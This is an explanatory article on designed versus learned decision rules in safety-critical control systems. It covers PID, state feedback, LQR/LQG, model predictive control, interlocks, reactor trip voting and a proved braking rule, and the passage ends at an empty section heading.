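# Control-theoretic rules and learned decision rules in safety-critical systems

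## Controllers, decision rules and safety assurance

A controller is the part of an automatic system that reads measurements and chooses actions, usually many times a second. Controllers keep airliners level, regulate the power of nuclear reactors, stop car wheels from locking under braking and dose insulin for people with diabetes. Each follows a decision rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. Engineers can derive the rule from a model of the machine and a list of requirements, which is the traditional approach in control theory, or have a computer fit it to data, which is machine learning. Where a wrong action can kill someone, the choice between these methods depends mostly on how much anyone can establish about the rule in advance and how well it works when circumstances change.

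### The feedback loop

Control engineers use the word "plant" for the system they want to control, such as a car or an aircraft. Sensors measure the plant, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as brakes, valves and motors carry out the command. The sensors then measure the plant's response, and the cycle repeats. Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* treats this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept in control. The computation follows a control law, which lecture notes from the University of Illinois define as the rule that turns sensor signals into actuator signals.

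Cruise control is an example of a feedback loop. The car slows a little as it starts up a hill, the controller gradually makes up the lost speed, and at the crest the car briefly runs too fast. The controller does this without measuring the hill. The main appeal of feedback is that it corrects for disturbances the designer did not account for in the controller. But as Åström and Murray point out, feedback can also make a system oscillate or run out of control, which is why control engineers care so much about proofs of stability.

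The state of the plant is the set of quantities that, together with the coming actions and disturbances, determine what the plant does next. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the meeting ground of the two fields, write the loop in a form that simplifies to two lines:

x′ = f(x, u, w)

u = π(x)

Here x is the current state, x′ the state one step later, u the action, and w any disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The function f describes how the plant behaves, which physics determines, and π is the decision rule, which people choose. Control engineers usually call π a control law or a feedback controller, while machine-learning researchers call it a policy. In practice, sensors usually give noisy readings of only part of the state, and the controller has to estimate the rest.

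### The braking example

A car approaches a stationary obstacle on a straight road. Its state consists of two numbers, the gap d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Every 0.5 s the controller reads both numbers and picks one of two actions:

- **Hold.** The car keeps its speed for the next 0.5 s, so the gap shrinks by 0.5v.
- **Brake.** The car slows at 6 m/s² until it stops. After t seconds of braking its speed is v − 6t, and it has covered vt − 3t² metres.

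The controller cannot reverse a decision to brake, but if it holds speed, it can decide again. For example, if a car is 60 m from an obstacle and holds its speed at 20 m/s, it will be 50 m away when the controller next decides, 0.5 s later.

A collision occurs if d reaches zero while the car is still moving. The rule has to prevent a collision from every state in which braking can still do so. It also must not brake long before it needs to, because a car that stops whenever it detects anything is safe but useless. The example assumes exact sensors, brakes that act instantly, and a road that always allows deceleration of 6 m/s². In real driving, each of these assumptions eventually fails.

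Because the state has only two numbers, a rule for this problem can be drawn as a map, with the gap on one axis, the speed on the other, and each point coloured to show "hold" or "brake". Designed and learned rules both produce such a map, but they differ in how the border between the colours is determined and in how we can know that it is in the right place.

### Where the rule comes from

A designed rule is one that engineers derive from a model of the plant and stated requirements. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) uses the example of an oven. The model is Newton's law of cooling, by which the oven drifts towards the temperature its heater setting would sustain. Suppose that temperature is 70°F with the heater off and 470°F with it fully on, and the requirement is 200°F. Then the right setting is (200 − 70)/(470 − 70), or 32.5% of full power. Every number in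 the rule comes from the model or the requirement, so an engineer can check each one separately. This rule does not use the oven's measured temperature, so a worn heater would leave the oven too cold. Feedback would fix that. For the braking car, an engineer would take the equations of motion above, add the ban on collisions, and work out the border by algebra.

A learned rule starts as a flexible function, now often a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable parameters. A training procedure fits those parameters to demonstrations, rewards or operating data. A learned braking rule might be a network that takes d and v as inputs and outputs "hold" or "brake". Its developers might train it on recordings of careful drivers, or let it practise in a simulator, with a penalty for each collision and a smaller one for each needless stop. Such practice can work without any knowledge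 of the plant's equations, but it comes with no built-in guarantee. In a table of the closed-loop guarantees that different methods offer, Schoellig and colleagues list "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning.

Design and learning can produce very nearly the same decision rule π. Automated insulin systems conventionally run model predictive control, a designed method that uses a model to plan several steps ahead. A 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes a six-patient trial of a system that replaced this algorithm with a small neural network. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small automatic doses fell within 0.0317 units of what the original algorithm would have given. Although a patient could hardly tell from the doses which one was running, the difference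 would be immediately apparent to an engineer who had to justify a dose.

Control theory and machine learning both use equations, optimisation and data. Much of classical control is optimisation. The linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook standard, is the rule that minimises a quadratic cost for a plant with linear dynamics, and model predictive control solves a new optimisation problem each time it acts. In system identification, engineers fit a model's unknown quantities, such as the weight and length of a pendulum, to observations of the real system. El Mabsout even classes the most widely used controller, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, as model-free, since it uses no model when it acts and practitioners often tune it by established recipes.

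Both kinds of rule can involve data and optimisation, so they are better distinguished by what is determined from the data. In system identification, an engineer estimates a few physical quantities from data and then derives the rule from the resulting model, whereas a learned rule is itself determined from data. Many methods fall in between. Some use a learned model of the plant inside an otherwise conventional controller. Others use an optimised table, for which a computer works out the best action in every state from a probabilistic model and a cost function, then stores the answers for lookup.

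The word "learned" also causes confusion because it suggests a system that is still learning. Most learned rules in safety-critical use are frozen, meaning that training ends and the parameters are fixed before the rule enters service. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to change. Designed rules can also be either static or changing, since an adaptive controller can repeat its system identification while it runs.

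| | Rule stays fixed in service | Rule changes in service |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Cruise control with set parameters | Controller that re-estimates the plant's properties as it runs |
| Learned | Network that developers train, install and leave alone | Network that continues to train on the job |

### Two senses of adaptability

People who call learned controllers adaptable may mean either that one fixed rule copes with many different situations or that the rule itself changes.

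The usual argument for machine learning in safety-critical systems is that it can cope with variety. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, with open worlds, which contain obstacles, road conditions and vehicles that nobody anticipated. Highly automated cars have to work in open worlds, and the report's committee sees flexibility there as a key reason for considering machine learning at all. This flexibility does not require the decision rule to change after training. A network trained on rain, darkness and roadworks may handle all of them with its parameters frozen, but it may not handle conditions absent from its training.

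On a wet road, the braking car's tyres can slow it at only 4 m/s². A fixed rule can handle this if it takes road grip as a third input and brakes earlier when grip is low. A changing rule would lack this input and would instead shift its border after a few stops had taken longer than expected. It would presumably do badly on the first of those stops.

The line between the two senses depends partly on what one counts as the controller's state. If the controller stores an estimate of grip and updates it by a fixed formula, one can count the estimate as part of the state, and then the rule never changes. Engineers can analyse the formula and the rule together, which is reasonable to attempt when the estimate is one number but much harder when a million network parameters change.

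### Safety, risk and assurance

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes this definition from an earlier paper by John Knight. No such system is perfectly safe, and the National Academies define safety by degree. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level. The same aircraft may face different standards in military service and when carrying paying passengers, and the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any airline could. Modern aviation has a very strict standard. At the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, 0.11 per million flights, someone who took one flight every day would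 go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

A system can be safe without anyone knowing that it is. A car whose braking network was trained over a weekend might never hit anything, but nobody would have had good reason to expect that beforehand. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds or will hold. In safety assurance, the claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

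Part of the evidence comes from verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and part from validation, which checks that the specification is the right one for safety. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows whether the product "was realized right" and validation shows whether "the right end product" was realized. An engineer can verify, by proof, that a braking rule prevents every avoidable collision under the equations given earlier. If the obstacle is a cyclist riding towards the car, the proof is still correct, but the car may hit the cyclist. Validation is meant to catch this problem, preferably early. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a talk to systems engineers, apply both checks to the requirements as well as to the finished product, so that someone checks whether the requirements are right before anyone builds to them.

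A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to a series of disasters that includes the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. He illustrates it with an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The safety case must specify which pump is meant, what counts as routine use, and what counts as adequate (here, that the makers have reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable). The top claim then splits into one claim for each known hazard, which are blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Each of these splits further until test results or analysis can support the resulting claims directly.

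Hawkins also wants people writing a safety case to challenge it as they write. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure that the case rules out. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim may still be true, as when the test data turn out to come from a different model of pump. The crash of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 showed why such challenges are needed. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reported on the accident, found the Nimrod's safety case "riddled with errors" and concluded that proper care in preparing it would have saved the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues see a related weakness in the safety cases now appearing for frontier AI models, which tend to rely on tests of the finished model and include little about decisions made during development.

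Learned rules make all of these assurance methods harder to apply. In conventional aircraft design, as the FAA describes it, engineers derive each low-level requirement from a higher one and can explain the connection. In a designed braking rule, the 6 in the formula is the car's deceleration. Engineers cannot trace any single weight in a trained network to a requirement or physical quantity in this way, so their explanation does not extend inside the network. The National Academies also note that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while safety standards call for failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since one misread image need not cause an accident, but the committee thinks the gap is so wide that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it.

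Assurance is even harder when the rule changes after deployment. Under the FAA's approach, a manufacturer may record data in service, use it to retrain a frozen rule and release an update, but every new version has to go through safety assurance, which limits the frequency of updates. If a rule keeps learning in flight, nobody can qualify each version separately, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA still treats that as a research topic.

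## Feedback laws that turn measurements into actions

The most common designed rule is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which acts on a single number. That number is the error e, the difference between the value an operator wants (the setpoint) and the value a sensor reads. A PID controller adds up three terms to get its action:

u = kp × e + ki × (e accumulated over time) + kd × (rate of change of e)

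Engineers choose the three gains of a PID controller, kp, ki and kd. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of regulatory controllers used PID.

### The three terms of PID control

The proportional term responds to the present error. Suppose a car on cruise control at 20 m/s comes to a 4° hill. In Åström and Murray's model of the car, a purely proportional controller with a gain of kp = 0.75 would let the speed settle about 0.7 m/s too low. The car would not return to 20 m/s on the hill, because the controller adds throttle only while there is an error. A higher gain reduces the remaining error but makes the loop more likely to oscillate. On another of their test plants, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17%, and a gain of 8 makes the loop unstable.

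The integral term adds up past errors, so it keeps changing while any error remains. The car can therefore settle only at a speed where the error is zero. This lets cruise control recover the speed lost on a hill without measuring the slope, provided the loop settles.

Integral action can make a controller overshoot when an actuator reaches its limit. In one of Åström and Murray's simulations, the car loses speed on a 6° hill steep enough to open the throttle fully. The engine then produces only slightly more torque than it needs to overcome gravity, so the car regains speed slowly while the integral term keeps growing. When the car gets back to its set speed, 20 s after reaching the slope, the controller is still commanding more than full throttle. The car overshoots and takes another 15 s to settle. Engineers call this buildup windup. A common remedy feeds the difference between the commanded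 and actual throttle back into the integral term to stop it from growing.

The derivative term responds to the error's rate of change. Together with the proportional term, it is equivalent to proportional control of a forecast error, found by extending the current trend in a straight line for kd/kp seconds. This damps oscillations, but sensor noise makes the measured rate of change fluctuate, so engineers often leave the term out. On more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, 94.4% of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms.

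The usual methods for tuning a PID controller don't need a model of the plant. In one method, which Ziegler and Nichols published in the 1940s, the engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms and raises the proportional gain, kp, until the plant starts to oscillate. The gain at that point and the period of the oscillation determine all three controller settings. For example, the engineer sets kp to 60% of that critical gain. Åström and Murray think the method uses too little information about the plant and produces loops that lack robustness. It also takes the plant to the edge of instability, which may be acceptable for a tank of warm water but makes the method unsuitable for an airliner.

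### State feedback and a proof of stability

State feedback uses every quantity in the plant's state, where PID uses one error. In its linear form the law is u = −Kx, where K holds one gain for each quantity. The simplest case has a single state x, the plant's deviation from where it should be, which changes from step k to step k + 1 as follows:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

If the controller does nothing, the deviation x grows by 20% a step and is about six times as large after ten steps. Under the law u = −0.7x, where u is the correction added at each step, the deviation is instead multiplied by 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 each step. A deviation of 8 then shrinks to 4, 2, 1 and so on.

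To prove that a law like this is stable, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Here V = x² works. Each step changes x to 0.5x, so V falls to a quarter of its previous value and x must approach zero. This proof covers every starting point, whereas simulations can test only a finite number of them.

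Repeated halving obviously leads to zero, so that case doesn't need a theorem. The method is useful for nonlinear plants with several states, where engineers usually cannot solve for the future motion but may still be able to show that V falls. Schoellig and colleagues also give a version for plants with disturbances. If gusts can push x by up to 1 at each step, V still falls whenever x is more than 2 from the target, so the plant ends up within about 2 of the target, though it may never settle exactly on it.

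### How wrong the model can be

The coefficient 1.2 came from a model, and the real one may differ. If its true value is a, the closed loop is (a − 0.7)x, and V falls as long as a − 0.7 lies between −1 and 1. The loop is therefore stable for any a strictly between −0.3 and 1.7. This range is a robustness margin, which is how far the plant can depart from the model before the law stops working. The actuator's strength also has a margin. If the actuator delivers g times the commanded action, the loop is stable for g between about 0.29 and 3.14.

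These margins cover errors in numbers that appear in the model. They don't cover things that the model leaves out, such as delay. If each measurement arrives one step late, the controller applies −0.7x(k−1), and the plant follows

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.7x(k−1)

The standard way to analyse this is to look for motions that are multiplied by a fixed factor z at each step. The factor must satisfy z² = 1.2z − 0.7, whose two roots are complex numbers of size √0.7, or about 0.84. The plant now oscillates, but each swing is smaller than the last. The law still stabilises the plant, but the actuator can now be at most 1.43 times as strong as modelled, down from 3.14.

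With a two-step delay, the equation is z³ = 1.2z² − 0.7, and its largest roots have magnitude 1.06, so the oscillation grows by about 6% a step and doubles roughly every 12 steps. The algebra in the original proof was correct, but V fell to a quarter only because the action depended on the current x.

Choosing a different gain moves the margins around:

| Gain K | Next state, on the model | True coefficients tolerated (no delay) | Longest delay tolerated (coefficient 1.2) |
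|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8x | −0.6 to 1.4 | Two steps |
| 0.7 | 0.5x | −0.3 to 1.7 | One step |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 to 2.2 | None |

The high gain performs best on the model, where it removes any deviation in a single step, and also when the plant is more unstable than expected. But it fails if a measurement arrives one step late. Before choosing a gain, an engineer has to know whether unexpected instability or delay is more likely.

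### Choosing the gain by optimisation

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) derives the gain from a cost. Suppose the designer charges 0.56x² + u² at each step and wants the smallest total over all future steps. For a linear plant, the smallest total from state x is Px² for some number P, and P has to satisfy an equation known as the Riccati equation. In this example it is

P = 0.56 + 1.44P/(P + 1)

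The solution is P = 1.4, and the best gain is 1.2P/(P + 1), which is 0.7. The function Px² is also a Lyapunov function, because it equals the total future penalty from state x and decreases at each step by the penalty incurred in that step.

The optimal gain depends on the weights. Replacing 0.56 with 0.02 gives a gain of 0.4, and setting the weight on action to zero gives 1.2, so every gain in the table is optimal for some cost function. The label "optimal" therefore gives little information about a controller unless the cost function and the model are also known.

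LQR does guarantee, however, that a continuous-time loop stays stable if the actuator has at least half its modelled strength. The loop also tolerates an extra lag of up to 60° of phase, or one sixth of an oscillation. Sampling weakens these guarantees, which is why the example has an upper limit of 3.14.

### Doyle's counterexample

The LQR guarantee applies when sensors measure the whole state. They seldom do, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by running a model alongside the plant and correcting the model's state whenever its predicted measurement differs from the actual one. Applying the LQR gain to this estimate gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

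In 1978 John Doyle published a paper on the stability margins that LQG controllers guarantee, with the abstract "There are none." He proved this with a plant that has two states and one sensor. The design yields a control gain f and a filter gain d, neither of which can be below 4, and the loop can be stable only if the true actuator strength is less than 1 + 1/(df) times its modelled value, which allows an increase of about 6% at most. This margin shrinks towards zero as the designer penalises errors more heavily or assumes larger disturbances, both of which engineers of the time often did in the hope of making a design less sensitive.

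*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) analyses a sampled version of the example. The optimal controller is stable only while the actuator's strength is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the modelled value, so an actuator more than 0.07% too strong destabilises it.

This happens because the filter contains a copy of the model, including the actuator's modelled strength. If the real actuator is slightly stronger, the filter's predictions are wrong and the controller acts on a wrong estimate. The optimisation does nothing to prevent this, because it ranks controllers only by their performance on one exact plant. A controller that would fail on a plant that differs by 0.07% can therefore still rank first.

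Learning the controller instead of deriving it doesn't help if the objective is the same. Venkataraman and Seiler also used reinforcement learning to search for a policy from 30,000 random starting points, rewarding low LQG cost. The best policy had an LQG cost about 8% above the optimum and a range of only 0.9633 to 1.0109. They widened the margins by adding random perturbations to the plant's input during training, with some loss of performance. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a limit on how well any algorithm can learn such a controller from a fixed dataset. For some classic fragile plants, the limit implies that learning a good controller takes a lot of data.

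Doyle's result rules out a margin guarantee that holds for all LQG controllers, but a particular design may still have ample margins. Engineers therefore have to work out the margins for each design. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) bounds the model error that a given LQG design can tolerate, based on the properties of that design.

LQG controllers can still have poor stability margins. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares controllers for the mirror alignment of the LIGO detectors. Every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had poor phase margins, while the hand-tuned one met the stability requirements. Adding an explicit robustness bound to the optimisation fixed this. Such methods descend from research in the 1980s that Doyle's counterexample prompted,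 according to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025).

### Model predictive control

The law u = −0.7x also relies on an actuator that can deliver any input the formula gives. Suppose the actuator can deliver at most 1 in either direction. The plant still recovers from x = 4, moving to 3.8 and then 3.56, but from x = 6 it moves to 6.2 and then 6.44, and the deviation keeps growing. Beyond x = 5, the deviation grows by more in one step than the actuator can remove, so no controller could bring the plant back.

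Model predictive control (MPC) builds limits like this into the decision. At each step, the controller:

1. measures or estimates the current state;
2. uses the model to find the sequence of future actions with the lowest cost that respects every limit over a fixed horizon;
3. carries out the first action, discards the rest and starts again at the next step.

Replanning makes this a feedback law, because each new plan starts from the plant's actual state. A plan can be safe for its whole length, though, and still lead to disaster right after it ends.

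The braking car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle, with a controller that favors holding speed and plans only 1 s ahead. When the car is 20 m from the obstacle, holding speed for one step and then braking is still an acceptable plan, because it leaves a gap of 0.75 m at the end of the 1 s, so the controller holds speed. At 10 m no acceptable plan exists, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 17 m/s with its brakes fully on.

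The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a state from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely. For the car, this means standing still short of the obstacle. With this requirement and a 4 s horizon, the controller brakes at 40 m, because braking from 20 m/s takes 33.3 m and holding speed for another step would leave only 30 m. The car stops with 6.7 m to spare. The controller also never runs out of acceptable plans, because it can always follow the rest of the old plan and then stand still. This argument holds only if the model is accurate, and most stability proofs for MPC also assume that the controller can measure the whole state. If an estimator supplies the state instead, Doyle's warning applies again.

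The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) calls MPC the most successful advanced technology in process control, but it rarely replaces PID there. In a typical plant, the slower predictive controller calculates setpoints, and PID loops below it make the moment-to-moment adjustments. IFAC (2019), the international federation for automatic control, asked the members of its industry committee, most of whom have spent their careers in industry, which methods had had a high impact. In that survey, 91% chose PID, 62% chose MPC and only 26% chose robust control, the field that grew up around problems like Doyle's.

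### Gain scheduling

A gain of 0.7 fails if the plant's coefficient rises from 1.2 at low speed to 1.9 at high speed. The classical solution is gain scheduling, in which engineers pick a set of operating points, such as combinations of speed and altitude, approximate the plant by a linear model at each, and design a gain for each point. In service, the controller interpolates between the stored gains according to its measurements. In the example, the schedule is still a fixed rule, but it takes speed as an extra input. A gain of 0.7 at low speed and 1.4 at high speed gives a closed loop of 0.5x at both.

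LQR suits this approach because it guarantees stability margins at every flight point in a full design. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares it with backstepping for suppressing an aircraft's rolling oscillation. The two had equally large margins on the plant tested, but backstepping does not guarantee its margins at every flight point.

A plant can be stable at every operating point and still become unstable as it moves between them. Consider a plant with two states, p and q, and two modes. In the first mode, the next p is 0.5p + 2q and the next q is 0.5q. In the second, the next p is 0.5p and the next q is 2p + 0.5q. In either mode alone, both states converge to zero. But if the plant starts at p = 0 and q = 1 and alternates between the modes, starting with the first, it reaches p = 1 and q = 4.25 after two steps, and the state keeps growing.

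A real schedule normally changes much more slowly than this, and engineers both rely on that and test it. NASA's Space Launch System, which first carried astronauts on 1 April 2026 (Drake, 2026, *NASA’s Artemis II launched on first crewed moon mission*), flies a gain-scheduled PID controller with an adaptive component that can change the overall gain only within set limits. Engineers calculated the rocket's baseline margins from linear models that treat each moment of flight separately. *Time Domain Stability Margin Assessment* (Clements) describes a complementary check, simulating the flight along its trajectory while gradually raising the gain or the delay.

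### Checking a designed law in practice

A reviewer of the one-state law only has to check one gain and the assumptions about the coefficient, the delay, the actuator's limits and the accuracy of the measurement. A real flight controller has many more gains and filters, but engineers can still calculate what the loop will tolerate.

Engineers can set a standard for stability margins in advance. For crewed launch vehicles, Dennehy, VanZwieten and Wall (2022), in *Treatment of Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reductions for Crewed Missions*, cite guidelines of 6 decibels of gain margin (a factor of two) and 30° of phase margin. When analysts vary the model's parameters across their expected ranges, the guidelines fall to 3 decibels and 20°. NASA's commercial crew programme treats the guidelines as expectations and may accept a shortfall if the analysis justifies it.

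Even a large margin is reliable only if the model used to calculate it is accurate. Dennehy and colleagues say the analysis should include delays, the rocket's bending and the sloshing of its propellant. They show that two tanks can each pass the usual slosh test but be unstable together. A smooth flight doesn't prove that the rocket is stable, because the flight may not have disturbed the propellant enough to reveal the problem.

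Modelling errors contributed to the failure of three American rockets in the 1990s. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, attribute the loss of the first Pegasus XL in 1994 to poor aerodynamic modelling. In 1995 a Conestoga flew with the wrong value for one of its bending frequencies, and the control system and the bending amplified each other until the steering ran out of hydraulic fluid. A modelling error on the first Delta III, in 1998, led to excessive roll commands, which also used up that rocket's hydraulic fluid.

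In each case engineers had a model they could correct, and a ground vibration test can measure a Conestoga's bending frequency. For some other plants, they have no such model. A designed braking law needs the gap d, and if the car's only sensor is a camera, the system has to estimate d from images. Nobody knows how to write equations that do this for every obstacle in every kind of light.

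## Mode logic and interlocks, and how they are proved safe

A feedback law computes how hard to push an actuator. Much of the automation in an aircraft or a power plant makes discrete decisions instead, such as whether to shut down a reactor or which feedback law to run. Engineers write these decisions as logic, and they can often prove properties of that logic that no amount of testing could establish.

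### State machines and interlocks

A state machine is a list of modes and the conditions for moving between them. The braking car has only two modes, hold and brake, and can change only from hold to brake. Real controllers have far more. Logic with 40 on/off memory cells has about a trillion possible combinations, too many to test one at a time. But programs called model checkers can often check all the reachable ones by handling large groups together.

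An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met. A microwave oven does not run with its door open, and an airliner's thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, stay locked in flight. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb, and all 223 people on board died.

An interlock can fail by allowing an action it should block or by blocking an action that somebody needs. Designers usually decide which failure is worse and design the system so that faults cause the other one. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods in and stops the chain reaction. The grid loses the reactor's output, but the shutdown is safe. The choice is harder for thrust reversers, because an aircraft that cannot brake on landing is also in danger.

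### Voting in a reactor trip system

A reactor trip is an automatic emergency shutdown. In a common arrangement, four separate channels measure the same quantity, such as coolant pressure, and the reactor trips if at least two of them report a value beyond the limit. Suppose each channel has a probability of 0.01 of failing to respond when it should, and that the failures are independent. The system then fails only if three or four channels fail together, which has a probability of

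4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ = 0.00000397

or about 4 times in a million demands.

The vote also has to prevent needless shutdowns. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has the same probability, 0.01, of signalling a trip at a routine check when nothing is wrong. The voting rules then compare as follows:

| Voting rule | Missed trips per million demands | False trips per million checks |
|---|---|---|
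| One channel alone | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two | 100 | 19,900 |
| Both of two | 19,900 | 100 |
| Two of three | 298 | 298 |
| Two of four | 4 | 592 |

Two-out-of-four voting causes twice as many false trips as two-out-of-three voting but fails to trip when needed only 1/75 as often. Technicians can also take one channel out of service for maintenance and leave the other three running as a two-out-of-three system.

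The figure of 4 in a million depends heavily on the channels failing independently. The four channels may share a calibration procedure, a piece of software or a room that floods. If 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four, shared causes alone defeat the system with a probability of 0.05 × 0.01, or 500 times in a million demands. The original 4 are negligible beside those 500, and a fifth identical channel would make almost no difference. Engineers call the loss of several channels to one shared cause a common-cause failure. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all of the plant's emergency generators.

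Separate rooms and different kinds of sensor reduce the risk from floods and bad calibration. They protect less against software faults, because four copies of one program will all produce the same error on the same input. Even four programs by four different teams can fail together if the teams worked from the same mistaken requirement.

### Flight-envelope protection

The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, so they can limit what the pilot can command. In the Airbus A320's normal mode, which Airbus calls normal law, the computers keep the aircraft below its stalling angle even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. They also limit the bank angle to 67° and the load on the airframe to 2.5 g.

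These limits depend on measurements of airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The A320 has three sets of sensors for them. If one set's readings differ from those of the other two, the computers discard that set and stay in normal law. If they lose a second set, they have nothing to compare the third with, so they switch to alternate law, which keeps the limit on load but no longer guarantees protection against a stall. Further failures, or lowering the landing gear while in alternate law, bring on direct law, in which the stick directly sets the angle of the control surfaces.

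Each change sensibly removes the functions that depended on the lost data, but it also leaves pilots with a less forgiving aircraft just when something has gone wrong. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the computers changed to alternate law, as designed. The crew then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, which normal law exists to prevent, and all 228 people on board died.

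### An invariant for the braking rule

The braking car's logic is simple enough to prove safe by hand. The car brakes if d is below 0.5v + v²/12, where v²/12 is the distance it needs to stop from speed v when decelerating at 6 m/s², and 0.5v is the distance it covers before the controller's next decision. At 20 m/s the threshold is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. Here the invariant is d ≥ v²/12, which means the car has room to stop. By induction, it is enough to assume the invariant holds at one decision and show that it stays true until the next.

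- **Hold.** The rule allows this only if d is at least 0.5v + v²/12. Over the next half second the speed stays the same and the gap shrinks by at most 0.5v, which leaves at least v²/12 throughout.
- **Brake.** After t seconds the gap is d − vt + 3t². The distance needed to stop is now (v − 6t)²/12, which multiplies out to v²/12 − vt + 3t². Both have fallen by the same amount, so the gap is still long enough. Once the car has stopped, neither changes.

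The invariant therefore holds at every moment if it held at the start. While the car is moving, v²/12 is positive, so the gap is also positive and the car has not hit anything. If the invariant was false at the start, no rule could have prevented the collision.

The states with d ≥ v²/12 form a safe set, a set of harm-free states in which the controller can always keep the plant. The rule is also no more cautious than necessary. Whenever it calls for braking, holding speed for another half second would leave less than the stopping distance, so any safe controller would have to brake then. This makes the rule useful for overriding a less trustworthy controller as well as for driving the car itself. From 60 m away at 20 m/s, it brakes at the same point as the predictive controller with a 4 s horizon, but without planning ahead at every step.

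Fulton and Platzer give a more general version of this problem in *Safe AI for CPS*. Their car can accelerate, its brakes are subject to disturbances, and the maximum acceleration, braking power and reaction time are symbols instead of numbers. With no acceleration, no disturbance, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², their condition for not braking reduces to the rule above. Developers can prove such statements in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. It checks every step of the proof, and one proof covers every value the symbols may take.

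A driving controller has to reach its destination as well as stay safe. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) models a controller from Autoware, a package of open-source driving software. It uses a loop invariant to prove the model safe, much as above, and separately proves a liveness property, that some control strategy brings the vehicle to its target.

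### The same rule on a wet road

Suppose the road allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s². The proof now fails at the braking step, because the gap shrinks faster than v²/12 does. In the worst case, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is exactly 43.3 m from the obstacle when the controller makes a decision. The rule permits it to hold speed, so braking starts with 33.3 m left, when the car needs 66.7 m. Its speed at the obstacle is

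√(20² − 2 × 3 × 33.3) = √200 = 14.1 m/s

or about 51 km/h.

An engineer could design for 3 m/s² from the outset. The rule becomes "brake if d is below 0.5v + v²/6", the same proof still works, and the threshold at 20 m/s rises to 76.7 m. On a dry road the car then brakes 33 m earlier than it needs to. Fulton and Platzer handle disturbances this way, by subtracting the worst one from the braking power. They argue that a safety proof should cover every possible disturbance, not just the likely ones, because something with a 5% chance may well happen at some point during a long drive.

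Somebody still has to decide which road conditions the rule must allow for, because a theorem prover cannot settle that. On ice the car might decelerate at only 1 m/s², and a rule that allowed for this would make a car travelling at 20 m/s start braking 210 m from an obstacle. Few people would accept such early braking on a dry road. The alternatives are to measure the grip, which adds a sensor that can fail, or to exclude ice from the stated operating conditions.

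### Proof on an industrial scale

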